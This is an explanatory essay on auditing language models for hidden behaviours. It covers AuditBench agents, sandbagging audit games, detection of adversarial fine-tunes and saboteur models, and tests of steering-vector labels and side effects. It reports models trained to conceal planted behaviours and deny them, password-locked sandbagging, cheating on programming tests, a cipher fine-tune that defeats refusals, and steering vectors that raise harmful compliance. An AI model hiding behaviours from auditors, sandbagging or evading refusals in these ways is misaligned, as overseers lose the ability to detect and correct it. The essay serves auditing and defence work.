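To succeed, an auditor has to find the motive behind the model's habits, and three of the four human teams did, according to *AuditBench*. But four teams are too few to separate the effects of access and skill, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* cites these problems as reasons to use AI agents as auditors, since researchers can run an agent many times from the same starting point and change only its tools.

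Anthropic's agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, solved the game in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to success, but they overlapped. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of concepts learned from activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents succeeded when the dictionary was trained on the same data as the target model, and failed when the dictionary's training text left out the invented documents. The dictionary may therefore have been a complicated way of searching for those documents.

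The researchers then took away the training data and gave the agents a tool made of two copies of the audited model. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. To train the tool, an auditor needs the model's weights but can use ordinary text. Agents with this tool and plain chat could find the hidden motive without any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found the chocolate labelled as a known bias of reward models.

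The tool has to read the right layer. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. The descriptions can also contain false details, so the agent has to check them.

Giving agents more training data to search did not always help. Agents that could search only the early training text did better than agents with all the training data. The agents with all the data expected the problem to come from the later stages and searched there first, but the invented documents were in the early text. An outside auditor who receives everything from a company could make the same mistake.

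### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing on a single model can't show which auditing tools work in general, so *AuditBench* plants 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, for a total of 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, are rare. The four versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour, through documents or example conversations, with two ways of training the model not to confess it. One is fine-tuning on answers with the confessions edited out. The other, KTO, also penalises the confessing answers, and it made the models harder to audit.

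The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Each of the 13 tool configurations gets 896 runs, 16 per model. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent had in addition to plain chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts generated in bulk | 58.0% |
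| Writing the user's next message, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening words the auditor supplies, in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, used one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tool works without access to activations, but it requires the auditor to send the model raw text without the usual chat formatting, which a chat window doesn't allow. "Outputs only" therefore covers different kinds of access, and a company could allow one while blocking another.

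Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest targets, the document-trained models without KTO. The average success rate on these models was 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On conversation-trained models without KTO, the success rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models with KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones.

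The success of bulk text completion depended on how the models were trained, so it doesn't show that a model's outputs are more informative than its weights. The tool reached 86.6% on the document-trained models without KTO and 82.6% on those with it, but gained much less on models trained on conversations. The document-trained models were trained on 40,000 documents about their own behaviour, so a tool that has them generate more documents suits them. On the conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than plain chat, and the best one improved on it by 2.1 points.

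Results also depend on how well each tool is built. *AuditBench* computed its honesty direction from one pair of contrasting answers and added it at every token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used 50 scenarios in which a model either admits or conceals a mistake, averaged the activations over whole answers, and steered only tokens that fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. In its tests, agents with this tool found the hidden behaviour in roughly 80% to 90% of runs on the document-trained models, compared with about 40% for the original honesty tool. The direction came from the unmodified Llama and still worked on the fine-tuned versions. A poor result for one steering vector is therefore weak evidence about access to activations in general. The tests did not include the conversation-trained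 models, on which most tools had failed.

Auditors who have a model's weights can also train it to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama to have known behaviours, then trained one LoRA that makes any of these copies report what it has learned. When they added the LoRA to the *AuditBench* models, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs. They give 53% for the next-best tool, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for text completion after correcting a fault in its models, so the real lead may be only one percentage point. The auditor also needs the original model to make the fine-tuned copies.

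### Why good evidence often went unused

The agents often had the evidence they needed and still gave the wrong answer. One *AuditBench* model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder picked up a concept for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which points almost directly at this behaviour, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that a clue fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the clue.

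In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the agent never tried it. Agents that could supply the opening words of an answer often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The bulk versions of these tools removed this problem by writing up to 100 varied prompts for the agent.

Other tools misled agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which the agents then spent their time investigating. Agents that received summaries from Petri, an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour, questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Overall, agents with Petri summaries succeeded in 30.9% of runs, slightly less often than agents with no extra tool.

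The same sparse autoencoder did help with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight with the autoencoder, which showed it concepts related to AI governance that prompted it to ask about specific laws. But with bulk text completion, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs without access to the activations.

An agent can also lose evidence when it summarises its findings. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, though not to hide it. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs and got all five right. The agent's report and average scores exposed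 only one of the three saboteurs, although the agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. The harmless models also misbehaved fairly often, which hid the difference in the averages.

The label on a declared edit would remove part of this difficulty for an auditor, but a company can just as easily declare the purpose of a fine-tune.

### Audits in which some models are harmless

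Every *AuditBench* model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark never penalises an auditor for wrongly suspecting a company. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless models. Its red team made two models that sandbagged, meaning they did worse on a test than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. The team also made three harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to look suspicious.

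In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and read activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. Classifiers that look for deception in the activations correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also flagged the odd habits.

In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models, and got two right. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models, and only one blue team, to estimate error rates reliably. Still, the results show that a success rate can be misleading when every model in the test has a planted behaviour.

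*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also uses further training as a test. An auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on examples of a behaviour, and how the model learns can show whether the behaviour was already there. The auditor does not need the situation that triggers the behaviour, but does need examples of the right kind of behaviour. Nobody has measured the method's error rates.

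### What an auditor can learn from the training data

Fine-tuning leaves a dataset that an auditor can read. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how much reading the dataset helps when a provider lets customers fine-tune its models. They collected eight fine-tunes that attack a model's safety training and five harmless ones. In each attack, the individual training examples look innocent enough to pass a content filter.

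An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 examined each fine-tune 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. A higher alarm threshold catches fewer attacks but produces fewer false alarms. The table shows the share of attacks caught at two false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
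| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and a Python tool | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data helps mainly by showing the agent what to ask. In one attack, a model was fine-tuned to read and write in a cipher. It still refused harmful requests in plain English, so ordinary questions did not reveal the attack. After reading three training examples, the agent worked out the cipher, sent a harmful request in it, and decoded the harmful reply.

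The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain. Only 100 of the audits with each set of tools were of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. If the threshold allows no false alarms, detection drops to 6.2% with all the tools but is still 45.3% with the smaller set in the fourth row, so which set is better depends on the results of one or two audits.

Some false alarms were also partly justified. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally stopped refusing harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent. This study classed the model as harmless, but an auditor checking what else fine-tuning had changed would want to know about the change in refusals.

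Training data doesn't always contain a visible clue. The attack that agents detected least often used a dataset of number sequences written by a misaligned model. When only 1% of the data was harmful, agents that read a few lines at a time usually missed it, but summaries of the whole dataset let them find it.

*AuditBench* contains an accidental example of training data explaining a fault that outputs alone could have revealed. Some of its models would finish an answer and then write the user's reply. The paper traces this to the KTO data, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of an answer. After the models were retrained on corrected data, the rate in the worst one fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test.

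A steering vector leaves a much smaller record than fine-tuning does, just the contrast prompts used to make it. If the vector is an average, an auditor can check that the prompts are genuine by recomputing it, but can't authenticate a fine-tuning dataset by retraining the model. In Egler and colleagues' setting, the provider knows the dataset is genuine because customers have to upload it to the provider. An outside auditor sees only what the company hands over, and the company in the flattery case could remove the conversations about warranties first. The dataset would still probably give an auditor more ideas about what to test, though none of these audits tested what an agent could predict from contrast prompts.

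### The missing comparison between edits and fine-tunes

All of these audits used behaviours planted by training, so they can't show whether auditors would find the same behaviour more easily if it came from a steering vector or an ablation. A search of arXiv found no study that plants the same behaviour both ways and has auditors examine both models blind.

The nearest evidence on edits comes from *Steering Awareness* (2025), which fine-tuned models to report when someone had steered them by adding a vector to their activations, then tested them on 121 concepts that the training had not covered. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected the steering 95.5% of the time and named the concept 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms. Without the training, models rarely did better than chance. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no steering at strengths below 1, but over 90% at a strength of 2. An auditor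 could use this method only with permission to fine-tune the company's model and run it inside the company's serving software. The study also did not compare steering with matching fine-tunes.

A fair comparison would need two models that behave alike. Panickssery and colleagues made their sycophancy vector and fine-tuned model from the same questions, so these would be a good starting point. Researchers could then adjust the strength of the vector and the amount of training until both models flattered equally often and wrote equally coherent text. Otherwise an auditor might identify the steered model only because a strong vector had garbled its answers. Flattery suits this test because it shows up in most conversations. A behaviour with a trigger, such as praising only Anthropic's researchers, would be harder to match with a fixed vector, although Wang and colleagues did train one that worked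 conditionally.

Sharing the source material matters because the format of the training data strongly affects how often audits succeed. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of *AuditBench* models and 22.2% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Comparing a steered model with a document-trained one might therefore mostly measure the effect of the documents. A vector made from multiple-choice questions gives a model no documents to recite, so bulk text completion would probably lose much of its advantage.

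The two models should also be matched on concealment. The *AuditBench* models learned to deny their behaviour, but a vector alone doesn't teach a model to do this. Researchers could write the vector into the weights and then train both models in the same way not to confess. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that weight edits of this kind survive later fine-tuning in models with up to 14 billion weights, but that the steered behaviour sometimes reverts anyway. The researchers would therefore have to measure the flattery again after the concealment training.

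The experiment should also separate how a change was made from the form it takes, because training can produce a single vector too. It would need to compare an ordinary LoRA, a fine-tune restricted to one vector, the computed vector written into the weights, and the same computed vector added while the model runs.

A blind audit would have to include harmless edits and harmless fine-tunes, so that false alarms count in the scoring. Finding the behaviour and identifying its cause should be scored separately, because, as *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) explains, a served model that behaves differently from its reference could have new weights, a hidden instruction, steering, or a different way of choosing tokens, and the difference in behaviour doesn't show which.

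Finally, some auditors should receive a declaration, which would give the vector and its label for the edited model and the dataset and its stated purpose for the fine-tuned one. Some of the declarations should be false or incomplete. In a fully blind audit, auditors don't get the short description that supposedly makes edits easier to check, so the audit can't test that advantage. If the researchers have matched the two models closely, auditors who see only outputs should do about equally well on both. Any advantage for edits should appear only when auditors can use the vector, the weights or the records.

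## Tests of whether a direction does what its label says

Even if the customer-service company gives an auditor a vector labelled "less flattery" and the auditor confirms that it is the one in use, the label could still be wrong. The label can stand for three different claims, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is that how far a text's activations lie along the vector's direction predicts how flattering the text is. A stronger claim is that moving the activations along that direction changes how much the model flatters. The strongest is that no other direction would do the same, which people often assume when they speak of "the flattery direction".

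### Reading a concept is easier than controlling it

Many directions in language models can be used to detect a concept in text but not to make the model express it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for both detection and steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the model's answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English.

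| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts, smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| One vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe (a trained classifier's direction) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

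The probe and the averaged vector detect concepts equally well, but the averaged vector steers the model more than twice as well. An auditor who checked only that flattering text lies further along the company's vector would learn little about how adding or subtracting the vector changes the model's behavior.

A bad label can also make a working direction look useless. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled sparse autoencoder concepts by matching them to the tags users had given Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, and a strength chosen separately for each concept, steering came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. They also kept only concepts with a strong influence on the model's output, so the result can't be attributed to the labels alone.

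### How far the effect holds across prompts

Early studies of steering reported average effects, which can hide a lot of variation. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors made with Panickssery and colleagues' method were often unreliable, even on prompts like the ones used to make them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises that study as finding that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant portion of inputs, partly because models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" or "Yes", even when the training pairs were balanced. It also reports that the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models tested, which suggests that the dataset matters more than the model.

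If a vector made 70 of 100 answers less flattering and 30 more flattering, the company's claim that the vector reduces flattery would be true on average but wrong for those 30 answers.

Newer results suggest that average effects are more predictable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, made vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, froze them, and tested them on new questions. The effects on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. The vectors transferred less evenly to open-ended writing, which is what a customer-service model produces. The average effect on similar questions therefore seems predictable, but the effect on a particular prompt or in a new setting seems much less so.

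An auditor with the company's example prompts can look for signs that a vector will steer poorly before using it. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), vectors steer better when the two sets of prompts are well separated in the model's activations. A broad label such as "less flattery" is also safer than a narrow one such as "no compliments on the customer's taste". *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could match prompting on the coarsest behaviours but fell well behind on finer ones.

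### When the effect is real but the label is wrong

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a vector that seemed to repair a model's logic. Llama-3.2-1B answered "entailment" to every question in their test, including whether "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice". They computed a vector from the difference between the model's successes and its failures. Adding it only on questions where the right answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy from zero to 100%. They then added it on questions that the model already answered correctly 99.6% of the time, and accuracy fell to 40.4%. The vector was pushing the model towards the word "contradiction", which the first test could not distinguish from better reasoning. Raising that word's output score directly had the same effect.

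The equivalent mistake for sycophancy is a vector that makes the model oppose the user. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, asking about each fact once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They used two models and scored the answers in two ways, which gave four scores for each kind of user. The anti-sycophancy vector improved all four scores when the user was wrong but lowered three of them when the user was right, so a company that tested only with wrong users would have reported an improvement in every score.

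The results were different when human raters read freely written answers to the same questions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the vector raised the share of answers with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. In Qwen3-14B it changed almost nothing, although the only good result in the scored test came from that model. An auditor's conclusion about whether the label is right can therefore depend on how the auditor measures the behaviour.

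A label can also be too narrow. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, made one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Instructing a model to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but the two vectors moved both scores in the same direction. At the lower strength, they produced word-for-word identical answers in between a fifth and more than half of cases, though in one of the three models this was mostly because neither vector had changed the answer. Most of each vector encoded a request to apply some ethical framework, and only 5% to 8% of its squared length distinguished Kantian ethics from utilitarianism.

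The same method did produce separate vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, so the problem depends on how much the two targets have in common. An auditor could compare the company's vector with vectors for "less friendly" and "shorter answers" made the same way. If the unfriendliness vector removed just as many compliments, "less flattery" would be a misleading name. The company's vector might well pass the same test against a vector for disagreement, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for praise and agreement are nearly at right angles.

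### Is the direction the only one?

Close to the model's current activations, steering changes the output scores by roughly $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. If some direction $n$ satisfies $Jn = 0$, adding it to $v$ makes no difference to the output. Take the flattery direction from the three-number example, $(0, 4, -2)$, and a model with two output scores:

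$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} = J\begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second vector has the same effects as the first, although the cosine between them is only 0.63. Here $n$ is $(1, 1, -1)$, and adding any multiple of it gives another vector with the same effects.

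Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* to claim that behaviour doesn't uniquely determine a steering vector. They tested two models on five traits, such as politeness, and found that adding random perturbations at right angles to the vector changed the trait scores little. However, the proof holds only for the linear approximation, and $J$ differs between prompts, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

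The paper's appendix shows that the outputs differed. Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards formality moved its next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perturbation of the same length as the steering vector moved them by another 40.9. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that different vectors can get similar trait scores.

Luo and colleagues offer firmer evidence, because they scaled every direction to disturb unrelated text equally. Random directions had on average 26.5% of the anti-sycophancy vector's effect. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector had 73%, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. The result covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, but it means that a direction only loosely related to the right one can have a larger effect than nearly every random direction. Wang and colleagues and Meral and colleagues also found that vectors retrained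 for the same task differed considerably from run to run. A company whose vector passes tests of behaviour can reasonably claim to have found *a* direction that reduces flattery, but not *the* direction.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Developers sometimes include a location in the label, such as the claim that an edit changes the layer where the model stores a fact. ROME edits a middle layer, chosen partly using causal tracing. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence until the model can no longer give the answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time to see where the answer comes back.

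Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used tracing to estimate where GPT-J stored 652 facts, then compared the results with the success of ROME edits at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME edits worked in most layers, including ones where tracing found little sign of the old fact. A working edit is therefore poor evidence that the developer edited the place where the fact was stored.

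Later work has mostly agreed, with exceptions. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence's phrasing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The layers it traced facts to matched the best layers for editing closely in one model (a correlation of 0.98) and weakly in another (0.33).

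Location may matter more when the aim is to erase a fact than when it is to plant one. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained personal details of invented people into chosen weights, so they knew where the details were stored. Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details but mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers supplied the correct weights, even a simple method erased the details well and resisted those attacks. However, they had scattered the chosen weights at random, and an ordinary model may store facts in places that are easier to find. Current tools can't reliably confirm a company's claim that it has removed a phone number from the weights that store it.

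### Steering as an auditor's own instrument

Auditors can also make their own steering vectors and use them to test models that nobody has steered. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, did this to check whether models' decisions depend on gender or race. They made a gender vector from sentences full of gender stereotypes and removed any mention of gender from 1,000 loan applications. As a model read each application, they ablated the gender direction, then added the vector at eleven strengths from masculine to feminine. The bias score is the slope of the line relating the vector's strength to the model's predicted chance of bad credit.

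The usual output-only test changes the stated gender and compares the predictions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions differed by 0.7 percentage points, while steering gave a slope of 5.1 points, with men rated as the worse risks. These sizes aren't directly comparable, because the slope depends on how the auditor scales the vector. But Cyberey and colleagues found a gap of 4.3 points in the same direction when the applications included first names given almost exclusively to boys or to girls. Steering had pointed to a dependence on gender that the usual test missed. The names test also needed only outputs, so an auditor without internal access could have found this dependence with a better-designed test.

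An auditor could find severe or modest racial bias in the same model, depending on which vector they used. In a simulated trial, models decided whether to convict a defendant based on one quoted remark. Saul-7B, a model built for legal work, had a racial bias score of 19.7 points with a vector made from dialect samples and 4.6 with one made from texts about racial identity. The two vectors came from different layers and had different scales, which probably explains some of the gap.

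Any disagreement between the two vectors about the direction of bias was trivial, which Cyberey and colleagues count in favour of their method. But in all four models, both vectors linked blackness to more convictions, whereas stating the speaker's race in the prompt led to fewer convictions of black speakers. Their agreement doesn't show that the vectors measure race alone. A vector made from dialect samples could also capture informality, for instance, which might affect a verdict based on a quotation. The auditor's own vector therefore needs the same checks as the company's.

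### Five tests for a labelled vector

An auditor who can run the model and add vectors to its activations could test the flattery label in this order.

1. Try the vector on new prompts, with the layer and strength fixed beforehand. The prompts should call for ordinary written replies and include customers who are right as well as customers who are wrong. The auditor should also count how many replies became more flattering, since the average would hide them.

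2. Compare it with random directions. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors of equal length left a model's overall score at about 3.22, while a vector for analogies raised it to 3.94. One random direction is not enough, however. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The auditor should use many, scaled to disturb unrelated text equally, and add vectors for rival labels such as "less friendly".

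3. Reverse the sign. Luo and colleagues' vector changed the score by +4.23 when added and −3.90 when subtracted, which random damage to the model would be unlikely to do. The sycophancy vector in the larger Llama 2 would fail this test, because the measured probability fell whichever way Panickssery and colleagues applied it.

4. Vary the strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) covered 150 concepts in three models and found that success rises with strength and then falls, with a useful range that differs from concept to concept. At too low a strength, the auditor may see no effect. At too high a strength, the replies may contain no compliments only because they no longer make sense.

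5. Recompute the direction from fresh prompts. Repeating the company's calculation on its own prompts shows only that the company reported its procedure honestly. New pairs written by the auditor show whether the direction depends on the wording of the old ones. A low cosine between the two vectors would not refute the label, since different directions can have similar effects, so the auditor should also compare what they do to the replies.

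The auditor should judge the model's replies directly, because checking a change with the same direction that was used to make it gives weaker evidence.

### The same question for a fine-tune

If the company fine-tuned the model instead, the label would describe the 5,000 support conversations with the compliments edited out. That description can be accurate but misleading, because training data can have effects that its contents don't suggest. Removing compliments also makes replies shorter, so the model might learn to be brief. Egler and colleagues' number sequences passed on another model's misalignment. With RLHF, the label is a reward measure. If the reward model mainly penalises phrases such as "Great question", the company's model could learn to flatter in other words.

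Most of the five tests can also be applied to fine-tuning. An auditor with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can run new prompts and strengthen or reverse the weight difference. Instead of a random direction, the auditor would need a control model fine-tuned on the same conversations with the compliments left in, like the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained for their backdoors. The auditor would also retrain on new conversations instead of recomputing the vector.

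The main difference is that thoroughly testing a vector's label takes much less compute than testing a fine-tuned model's. Luo and colleagues compared one vector with 960 others, whereas few auditors could train 960 control models. The vector's label may also be less likely to pass, since averaged vectors steered much less well than LoRA in *AxBench*.

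## Measured side effects of edits and of fine-tuning

A vector can be labelled accurately and still change behaviour that the label doesn't mention. The customer-service company's anti-flattery vector might also shorten the model's replies or make it refuse more requests. Fine-tuning the model on conversations without compliments might do the same. Researchers have measured the side effects of many steering vectors, knowledge edits and fine-tunes, but they have seldom run the same tests on all three.

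### Steering 67 behaviours one at a time

Ong, Sim and colleagues made the widest measurement of steering in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, giving examples, asking clarifying questions and refusing borderline requests, and computed a direction for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B along each direction at five strengths, collecting four answers per strength to each of 96 prompts, or about 128,000 answers per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

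For each pair of behaviours, a straight line was fitted to the scores for one behaviour as steering along the other grew stronger. The line's slope, multiplied by the range of strengths, gives the size of the side effect in points. The measurements cover only strengths at which the text stayed fluent and did not repeat itself, so an auditor could not have spotted these side effects by looking for garbled answers.

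In each model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. When Ong and colleagues steered along these directions, 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model give far more unrequested suggestions. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points in a small control test.

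About 64% of the variation in the results lies along a single axis from elaborate answers to terse ones, so a vector that makes a model explain more also tends to make it give more examples and take more initiative. An auditor who noticed longer replies would therefore have a clue to much of what had changed. But roughly half of the significant side effects stayed largely the same when Ong and colleagues removed the variation along this axis from the data.

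The scores depend on an AI judge. A second judge from a different model family ranked the answers in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93), but agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet the standard chosen in advance for only four behaviours.

### Forecasting a side effect from the unsteered model

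Comparing directions is a common but weak way to predict the side effects of steering. Ong and colleagues tested five versions of this method, and the best explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Even if the flattery direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, steering against flattery may still change refusals.

One problem with using similarity to predict side effects is that the similarity between two behaviors is the same whichever one is steered, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity to the refusal direction also failed as a safety check, because it did not correlate positively with the measured change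 in refusals in any of the three models.

The alternative that Ong and colleagues propose follows the vector part of the way through the model. They collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model and record the activations at two layers, the one where the vector will enter and another four to five layers later. From these they fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also fit a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$, which estimates the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast for a steering vector $v$ is

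$$\hat{M}_j = r_j^\top W v$$

A positive number means that adding $v$ should increase the behaviour, and a negative one that it should reduce it. Take the flattery direction from the three-number example, $(0, 4, -2)$, and suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wv = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_{\text{apology}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

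The forecast is 4 − 2 = 2, so adding the vector should make the model apologise more, and the company's subtraction should make it apologise less. Comparing the probe directly with $v$ would give −2, which has the wrong sign if $W$ is accurate.

Ong and colleagues checked whether the forecast had the right sign for the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects. It did for 68%, 78% and 71% of them in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain similarity between directions did almost as well, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The forecast was better than similarity at ranking side effects from most positive to most negative, and it also covers behaviours for which no working steering vector exists.

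The forecast is less good at finding the largest side effects. The tenth it flagged contained only about a fifth of them, although it predicted the correct sign for at least 90% of those it caught. The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour is affected, since some behaviours shift easily under almost any vector. An auditor choosing five behaviours to test first would do better with a list of those that had moved most under other vectors. Someone would have to make those measurements once for each model.

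The forecast lets the auditor avoid running the steered model, but the auditor needs the vector, the layer where it is added, and the unsteered model's weights to record activations at both layers. An auditor who has only outputs can't compute $W$, the probes or the product. A fine-tune has no declared $v$ to put into the formula. An auditor might try in its place the average activation difference that Minder and colleagues used to interpret narrow fine-tunes, but Ong and colleagues tested only steering vectors.

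### Harmless vectors and harmful requests

Unexpected side effects could matter most for safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who wants a more useful model and does not want to weaken its safeguards. They made one vector for compliance, using 100 harmless instructions paired with refusing and complying answers, and another for answering in JSON, a standard data format. They applied each vector to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, then sent the models 400 harmful requests from a public test set.

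Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON in every model by 6 to 13 percentage points. But the compliance vector also raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3, which had only two percentage points of unnecessary refusals to remove. The JSON vector, though unrelated to safety, raised that rate from zero to 11.5% in Llama 2.

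The vectors also made deliberate attacks more effective. One automated attack succeeded on 77% of the requests against the original Llama 2, on 95% with the compliance vector, and on almost 89% with the JSON vector. The success rates of two other attacks, tested on only 50 requests, rose by 4 to 14 percentage points.

Xiong and colleagues think the cause is in the first few words of the answer. Steering changed the model's next-token probabilities most at the start, where a model normally begins a refusal. If the answer opens with a curly bracket instead of an apology, the model has started to answer and tends to continue. In a preliminary experiment, making the compliance vector from harmful as well as harmless prompts reduced the damage.

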